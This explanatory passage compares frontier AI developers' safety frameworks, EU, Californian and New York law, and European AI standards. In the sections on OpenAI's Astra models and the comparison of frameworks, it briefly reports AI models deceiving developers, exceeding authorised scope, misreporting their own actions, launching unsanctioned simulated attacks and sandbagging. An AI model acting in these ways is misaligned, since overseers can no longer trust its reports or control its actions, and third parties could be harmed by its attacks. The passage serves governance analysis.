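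Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, whether it is a risk to rights or of physical injury. The engineering model fits this requirement least well for rights. Suppose the supplier retrains the tool and the gap in rejection rates falls from 40 percentage points to 2. A safety engineer would ask whether further improvement is worth the cost. A court hearing a woman's discrimination claim would ask whether the employer can justify the rule behind the remaining gap, and a low average risk doesn't settle that question.

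## What AI developers' frameworks mean by safety

In the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a model is safe enough if it is acceptably unlikely to cause severe harm, such as a biological attack. The harm could come from people who misuse the model, or from a misaligned model acting against its developers' intentions. The biased hiring tool from the previous section would not reach any of the frameworks' thresholds. Like Guide 51, the frameworks allow some risk to remain, but they cover only the largest harms, and the company that makes the model decides how much risk is acceptable.

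### Three frameworks side by side

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use capability thresholds, which describe things a model could do that would make severe harm more likely. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it, but OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 update when it rated a new model on 1 September.

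| | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research |
| Levels that trigger action | Four thresholds, without a common scale | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some domains |
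| Main safeguards | Filters, access controls, protection against theft of the model, internal monitoring | Safeguards against misuse, security controls, safeguards against misalignment | Limits on misuse, and graded security for the model's weights |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a trust | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
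| If a model passes a level | Anthropic applies its planned safeguards and publishes its reasoning; no automatic halt | High: no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Critical: safeguards during development too | Google applies a mitigation plan and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold, for example, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. The company then has to keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, reward outsiders who report ways around them, and guard the model's weights against theft, because a thief could run the model without the filters.

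Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that must explain why the benefits of the company's models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the same risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must also approve it.

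Google DeepMind reserves its strictest treatment for its Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added tracked levels and a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the changes, welcomes the new levels and a tougher security standard but calls the governance section thin. It also criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

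### Why everyday harm falls outside

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for choosing which dangers to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (the model adds to what people could already do), and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Discrimination by the hiring tool is plausible and easy to measure, but it fails the rest of the test because employers discriminated long before AI, the losses build up over years, and a court can order compensation. Wrong answers about interest rates fail for similar reasons. Anthropic's policy likewise focuses on catastrophic risks and refers readers to the company's usage policy and research on societal impacts for other concerns. So the bank with the credit-scoring system won't learn from the developer's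 framework whether the underlying model treats loan applicants fairly.

This narrowness is meant to let the senior staff who rule on each release examine three or four dangers closely, since they would do a worse job with forty. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the test leaves out dangers that nobody has yet named or can measure. That is a serious gap because the technology's abilities often surprise its makers, though OpenAI also keeps a second list of less well understood risks, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

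The companies also differ on which risks their frameworks cover. OpenAI's framework used to include mass persuasion among its tracked risks, but Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved the subject to other policies, including restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework later that year. A model that can talk large numbers of people into dangerous decisions is therefore a matter for the safety framework at Google and for usage policies at OpenAI.

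### "High" and "critical" on different scales

For biological weapons, OpenAI's High level covers help that lets someone with basic training create a known threat, which is close to Anthropic's first threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. Anthropic's second threshold also concerns new weapons, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred specialists with the necessary expertise.

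Google DeepMind uses "critical" for a lower level than OpenAI does. In version 3.0 of its framework, the critical level for weapons of mass destruction concerns help to actors with low or medium resources, which is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. A reader told that a Google model has "reached a critical level" and that an OpenAI model is "only High" could conclude that the Google model is more dangerous, even when the two have similar abilities.

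Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, so the two companies' thresholds cannot be compared in this area. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Critical level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level. An Anthropic model with the same ability would not cross a threshold for that reason alone, although Anthropic might still have to consider the ability when it assesses the risk of sabotage.

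Automated AI research is the one danger for which both companies give numbers. Anthropic's threshold has two conditions. AI progress must be twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, or the company must expect it to be, and automation must plausibly account for much of the increase. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is that AI delivers a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

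Suppose an advance takes 20 weeks without help from AI. Making it in 10 weeks would meet Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's requires 4 weeks, so a company that takes 7 weeks would meet only Anthropic's. This example is simplified, because the two companies measure from different baselines and each has an alternative test. Anthropic's threshold is also met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

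"Twice as fast" means that two years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the rate of progress would make that year's improvement 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. Doubling the rate of progress also differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

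### Systemic and catastrophic risk in law

Legislators have adopted the idea of capability thresholds but define the harm themselves. The AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may result from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, uses the term "catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and applies from January 2027.

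| Text | Term | Size of the harm | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's policy | Catastrophic risk | No general figure; examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems | Anthropic |
| AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure | Providers of the most capable models; the Act presumes that a model qualifies above 10²⁵ training operations |
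| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California |

An incident meets SB 53's definition only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A design fault in a model that advises hospitals could kill 60 patients without meeting this definition.

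Suppose a chemical attack kills 60 people and the attackers had expert-level help from a model. The attack would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but fall well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It would also have fallen short of the minimum of 100 people dead or seriously injured in the first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. OpenAI could still rate the model High, because its thresholds describe what a model can do, not how many people an attack has killed. The figures in these definitions matter most when a company estimates how bad a foreseeable attack could be, because an estimate of 60 deaths would be much easier to dismiss under OpenAI's definition than under California's.

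The thresholds for computing power differ as well. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model is above the European threshold and below the American ones, so its model may need a systemic risk assessment under EU law but not under California law. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out a procedure for meeting the AI Act's duties. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, they define measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and criteria for deciding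 whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they cannot proceed as planned and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, but neither company's framework covers the whole list. OpenAI's omits manipulation, and Anthropic's has no thresholds for cyberattacks or manipulation. Each company therefore needs further evidence for the AI Office, even if it follows its own framework fully. Anthropic acknowledges this by using separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. The policy also states that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as SB 53 defines it.

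Under the code, as under the companies' own frameworks, the signatory writes the tiers and the criteria. The AI Office can challenge them, and since August 2026 it has been able to back a challenge with fines. SB 53 leaves even more to the company. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. The statute therefore makes a company's promises legally binding while they remain in the framework, but it sets no minimum level of safety.

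### Anthropic changes what a threshold requires

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite. In 2023 the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2, from May 2025, turned this promise into a rule for deployment. Anthropic could release a model if it was far enough below the next threshold or if the required safeguards were in place. Before the rewrite, an edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed Anthropic among eight companies with conditions for halting development.

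The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The change matters if, for example, Anthropic has a model that dramatically accelerates AI research but its security could not stop a thief backed by a powerful state. Version 2.2 required much stronger security, so Anthropic would have had to stop. Under version 3.4 it need not stop, because security of roughly that strength is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic instead commits itself to ambitious research projects on security, extensive monitoring of its own AI development and a published account of the risks.

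Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also kept some commitments that depend on what competitors do. In its April change notes for version 3.1, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate.

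This argument is a better case for a conditional promise than for no promise. A company that fears being the only one to stop can promise to stop if the others do, and Anthropic's appendix on competitors partly does this. But the appendix applies only when Anthropic can be confident about what its competitors are doing, and Anthropic expects that it often won't be. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it's better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It describes the Risk Reports as valuable, though they still rely mostly on self-reporting, and warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

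Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the danger from automated research. METR saw the same confidential material as Anthropic and agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the two disagreed about whether the rule applied even though they agreed about the risk.

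On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers progress that the company expects as well as progress it observes. For someone who relies on the framework, whether Anthropic has met the threshold is now a separate question from whether this model has.

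Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees a nearly complete text. Crossing the threshold did not oblige the company to stop, but it announced a slowdown on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described this as a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic could therefore still hold back after dropping its commitment to pause, but outsiders could no longer work out from the policy when it would.

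### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI applied a stricter standard than its published thresholds require. On 7 August, it had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) had criticised OpenAI for not yet having worked out how to respond to a Critical model. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and releasing Astra, which *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) also dates to September. A Critical rating therefore does not necessarily prevent OpenAI from releasing a model.

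The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and one of whether it truthfully reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

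Both evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, while High and Critical describe what it can do. Version 2 of the framework sets no level of dishonesty that would bar OpenAI from releasing a model. GPT-6.1 Astra missed a company standard, so OpenAI's safety practice covered more than its thresholds did. On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain advanced training runs. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

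OpenAI's bar for release is high, but it is hard to use as evidence because nobody outside the company can see it. The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, even at a cost to the company. It is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which customers were using. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on the same day that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Astra 6.1 did worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's two tests, but without the pass mark, customers can't tell how narrowly GPT-6 Astra passed.

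### Should the author be able to move the line?

Developers have good reasons beyond convenience for wanting flexibility. Nobody knows in advance which test will show that a new kind of model is dangerous. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. Rigid rules can also enforce the wrong thing. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its deadline because staff had used the time to improve the tests. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

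Revisions let developers clarify their rules. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, for example, clarified whether "doubling" referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity. But frameworks now change so often that a name alone is not enough to identify which rules apply. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four since May 2024. A contract that requires a model to be "safe under its developer's framework" should specify the version, because otherwise the developer can change its obligations by publishing a new one.

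Jackson gives OpenAI credit for shelving the model but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one deciding. Users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and a competitor that is behind has even more to gain from ignoring a warning. His objection would hold even if every decision so far had been right, because a company that delays a release loses money immediately, while most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. A company free to correct a bad threshold can also relax a good one when it becomes expensive.

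Developers have accepted part of this criticism. Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies, and limit how fast AI may improve itself.

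Thresholds would still need to be flexible with outside judges, since a statute with a fixed test for biological weapons could be out of date within a year. But outside judges could prevent the company that wants to pass a threshold from revising it on its own. A regulator might let a company propose a new test but keep the old one in force until someone else approves the change. SB 53 requires only that the company publish a justification after the change.

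## How European standards are to make the AI Act's terms testable

The AI Act requires "an appropriate level" of robustness and a "sufficiently transparent" system, but contains no test for either. The EU expects technical standards to supply the tests. Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, write the standards, and the European Commission decides which ones have legal effect. By late October 2026 it had approved one, on quality management. Providers still had no official way to test robustness or transparency, and the first high-risk rules were due to apply in December 2027.

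### From a legal duty to a test

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. In February 2026, the European Commission explained how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The process has four steps.

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a standardisation request, a list of the subjects it wants them to cover. It sent the first one for AI in May 2023, before the Act was final, and a revised one in June 2025.
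2. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers, but they don't vote or draft.
3. Each draft goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. A formal vote by the national bodies normally follows.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and the request. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

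Citation makes the document a harmonised standard with a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may still prove compliance another way, but then has to make the whole argument itself.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers. Davenport explains that Annex ZA of a harmonised standard matches its clauses to provisions of the law. A clause that isn't listed there brings no presumption, so anyone who wants to reuse a test report should check the annex first. Citation can also be temporary, because the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

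EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems, is the first AI Act standard to complete this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and according to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October. Sources therefore date the standard differently, but only the October date matters for the presumption of conformity. The bank with the credit-scoring system can now use EN 18286 to organise how it designs, checks and documents its products, but the standard doesn't specify whether 40% accuracy on attacked payslips is good enough.

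### When standards are late

According to the European Parliament, CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional measures their technical boards took in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they let a standard skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well.

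MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that the leaders of several drafting projects objected and asked for the usual consensus-building back. The public enquiry survived, so outsiders could still comment. But without a formal vote, the national bodies can no longer reject a text because of how the drafters handled those comments. This matters because the standards' authority rests partly on agreement. The shortcut has also produced less than its supporters hoped, with one standard cited a year later.

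Delays to the standards were one reason the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, but the rules now have fixed dates and will apply even if the standards aren't ready. A provider with no standard to follow will have to show in its own way that its system is appropriately robust, without knowing in advance whether an authority will agree.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate. Like standards, these specifications give a presumption of conformity. They are more binding than standards because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

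In its February reply, the Commission said it was not planning to use this power for the time being. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Guidance would show providers how the Commission reads the Act, but following it would not give them a presumption of conformity. The Commission's reluctance is understandable, since writing common specifications would require much of the same expertise that JTC 21 has struggled to bring together, and industry would have less say in the result. But that reluctance also means the power puts little pressure on JTC 21, which is running late.

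Developers of general-purpose models are further from having a standard to follow than the bank is. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for them. It points them to the code of practice, which can help them show compliance but gives no presumption of conformity.

### Where each standard stands

JTC 21 has divided the Act's requirements among several documents. The table combines the July list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, with the European Parliament's update of 21 October. According to that update, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

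| Subject | Document | Latest status | Why it matters for the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited, with effect from 14 October 2026 | Covers the provider's procedures for all three |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development | Safety, and risks to fundamental rights |
| Trustworthiness: logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development | Records that someone can check later |
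| Trustworthiness: transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development | Information for deployers |
| Trustworthiness: human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development | Whether people can notice and stop a failure |
| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | In development | Faults, errors and changed conditions |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development | Attacks |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development | Discrimination, which most safety standards leave out |
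| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development | How someone checks compliance |

The numbering has changed. In an earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité, part 1 of prEN 18229 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, part 2 covered transparency. If a supplier promised in 2025 to follow prEN 18229-2, a customer who looks up that number today will find the wrong subject. Contracts should therefore give the standard's title and date as well as its number.

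The July list has no separate entry for robustness. It includes only major items, so JTC 21 hasn't necessarily dropped the subject, but its plans for robustness are less clear than those for transparency. A separate draft covers attacks, in line with the Act's distinction between robustness and cybersecurity. A laboratory that tests a system on both noisy and forged payslips will probably have to match its report to two standards.

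JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of how the documents fit together, with key terms and definitions. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative, without guidance or requirements. The JTC 21 overview may become the best place to look up what a term means across the documents, but following it will not give a presumption of conformity.

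### The ISO/IEC texts that Europe kept

Europe had already adopted several international texts on AI. They include the AI vocabulary (EN ISO/IEC 22989), the transparency taxonomy (ISO/IEC 12792), a framework for describing machine-learning systems (EN ISO/IEC 23053) and a technical report on bias (TR 24027). The last two appear in AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*. Europe also adopted TR 24029-1, on the robustness of neural networks. According to Tamponi and colleagues, this was the only international text on robustness that Europe had adopted by late 2025.

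"EN" in front of an ISO/IEC number means that Europe's standards bodies adopted the text, not that the text satisfies a law. Adoption is easy to confuse with harmonisation. Tamponi and colleagues call TR 24029-1 a "harmonised standard" at one point, but it is a technical report, and the Commission confirmed in February 2026 that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act.

The best-known standard that Europe found insufficient is ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management. The Commission assessed it against Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for Article 17 instead. In September 2024, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) reported that the committee had also declined to develop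 two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, including one on risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is about harm to people. Suppose the bank's system wrongly refuses 300 creditworthy applicants a year, and the bank loses €200 of profit on each.

Annual loss to the bank = 300 × €200 = €60,000

A €600,000 repair would take ten years to pay for itself, so a manager who considers only the bank's finances could reasonably leave the fault alone. Under Article 9 of the Act, the assessment has to start from the 300 people who didn't get a loan, and the bank's lost profit is a poor measure of what happened to them. The two assessments would be much closer if the bank made fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the bank decide whether to do that, while the Act requires it to consider applicants whatever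 its objectives are.

### The case for staying close to ISO

A company that sells in Europe, Japan and the United States would rather run one management system and one set of tests than three of each. Wherever a European standard departs from the international text, the company has to compare the two, and small firms are the least able to afford staff for that work. JTC 21's remit includes considering relevant international standards for adoption.

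Separate drafting also takes up experts' time. In July 2026 the ISO/IEC committee on AI had 44 published standards and 48 in development, while JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in development. Some of this work overlaps, as ISO/IEC has drafts on logging and human oversight, which the European trustworthiness series also covers. The European standards are already more than a year late, so there should be a good reason for writing a second document on logging.

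These arguments are strongest for standards that describe a measurement. The share of payslips that a classifier misreads, for example, is the same in Tokyo and Frankfurt. JTC 21 seems to accept this, since Davenport expects the European rules on accuracy to draw on ISO/IEC documents for classification and language tasks. The arguments are much weaker for risk and quality management, where the people writing a standard have to decide whose losses count. Europe has mostly written its own text where the purpose differs and borrowed where only the method matters. This division is sensible, although logging looks like a case for borrowing.

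### Who sets the pass mark

The Commission assesses standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits that last criterion awkwardly because a quality management system is a property of a company, but Article 17 requires one.

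In February 2025 about a dozen officials, some of them from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied the checklist to every draft standard for the AI Act. They identified the level of detail in the technical requirements as one of the main problems. Tamponi and colleagues, who want sector-specific standards, likewise expected the planned standards to have too little detail.

The drafts whose content is known let each provider choose its own threshold, although the checklist might seem to rule that out. ISO/IEC 24029-3 leaves the limit for robustness to the organisation, and ISO/IEC 23282, on language software, sets no pass mark. For software that identifies languages, the provider also chooses which languages the system has to tell apart. Both drafts are international, and the European draft on robustness could be stricter. But a single figure for all high-risk systems would make little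 sense because their uses differ so much.

Even a pass mark would not be enough, because, as Davenport points out, nobody has settled how many samples a test of language identification needs or how long they should be. Five words are enough for him to tell English from French, but American and British English are much harder to separate.

The bank's payslip classifier shows how much sample size matters. It was right on 95% of clean scans and 92% of noisy ones, a fall of 3 percentage points against a limit of 5. If the bank tests *n* clean scans and *n* different noisy ones, the usual 95% margin of error for the fall is:

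Margin = 1.96 × √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / *n*]

| Scans in each group | Margin, in points | Plausible range for the true fall | Is it below 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.8 | −1.8 to 7.8 | Unclear |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.8 to 5.2 | Probably |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 | Yes |

With 200 scans in each group, the bank could truthfully report a pass even though the true fall might be nearly 8 points. It could also repeat the test on new scans until it passed. A standard could prevent both without naming a threshold, by setting a minimum sample size and requiring the provider to choose its limit before the test and report every run. Such a test would be reproducible, but the provider would still choose the limit, and a regulator would have to judge whether 5 points was appropriate for loans.

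### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Because a committee makes these choices, its membership matters. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was not ensuring that AI standards were made openly. It asked for public access to experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents of meetings, and for a better balance of interests. In earlier written questions to the Commission, the group had pointed out that harmonised standards had mostly concerned product safety and would now explicitly address fundamental rights for the first time. The European Commission (2025) replied in January 2025 that it was not responsible for the content of standards and could only review them once drafted and decide whether to endorse them.

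The group and the Commission disagree about the make-up of JTC 21. According to Euronews (2025), the group counted 143 members, with 78 (55%) from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The Commission cites a questionnaire within JTC 21 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The two sources use different categories, and the questionnaire's results depend on who answered. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the committee's member list omits professional affiliations and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's.

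The Commission defends a central role for industry on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. If it applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standard-setting, AI providers could not take part at all. That is a good argument against excluding them, but it doesn't justify keeping participants' employers from the public. Trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses also take part, with EU funding. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management.

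The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration, since the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She still suggested several ways to increase openness. Two days later, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she publicly called on the Commission to make the development of standards more open. The Commission can only partly follow her suggestions on its own, because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules.

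Access to the finished standards is a separate problem, which the EU's Court of Justice has partly addressed. In March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, in a case brought by two non-profit organisations (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but holds that a standard becomes part of that law only once it is cited. Drafts and minutes stay confidential. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

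Standards are still sold after citation. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists its edition of EN 18286 from €149.80. Someone who doesn't want to pay can ask the Commission for access and rely on the 2024 ruling. Sales help fund standards work, and a bank can easily afford the price, but a rejected loan applicant may need several standards to find out what "robust" meant in her case. Tamponi and colleagues observe that researchers, too, often use other definitions because they can't freely read the official ones, which adds more meanings to words that the standards are supposed to define.

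## What crosswalks map and how to judge one

EN 18286 is the only finished European standard for the AI Act, so a provider with ISO/IEC or NIST evidence has to work out for itself how much of that evidence would count towards compliance with the Act. It might turn to a crosswalk, a document that maps the terms, clauses or controls of one regime to those of another. A control is a measure an organisation takes to manage a risk, such as keeping logs. Crosswalks differ in what they compare, and a match means much more in some than in others.

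### Terms, concepts and clauses

A crosswalk of terms puts two definitions of a word side by side. A crosswalk of concepts compares how two documents deal with a topic, whatever words they use. A crosswalk of clauses or controls pairs individual items, usually by number. The table takes one row each from NIST's crosswalk of terms with Japan's AI guidelines for business, NIST's crosswalk of concepts with the same guidelines, and Microsoft's clause mapping, which is on NIST's website.

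| Kind of crosswalk | Entry in NIST's framework | Entry in the other document |
|---|---|---|
| Terms: "safe" | AI systems should not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | Japan: businesses should not harm the lives, bodies and property of the people involved with AI |
| Concepts: decommissioning | Mechanisms and responsibilities for taking a system out of use safely | Japan: information for stakeholders after a service ends |
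| Clauses: security and resilience | Measure 2.7: evaluate and document both | ISO/IEC 42001: seven items, including staff roles, data for development and the impact assessment process |

In the row on terms, NIST describes a system, while the Japanese guidelines give businesses a duty. A company could breach that duty by recklessly using a system that is safe in NIST's sense. The two decommissioning entries cover the same topic, but hardly any evidence for one would serve for the other, because a plan for switching a system off can't replace a notice to customers. In the row on clauses, none of the seven ISO/IEC headings mentions security or testing, so a company could complete all seven items without ever testing its own system by attacking it.

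### The EU-US list of terms

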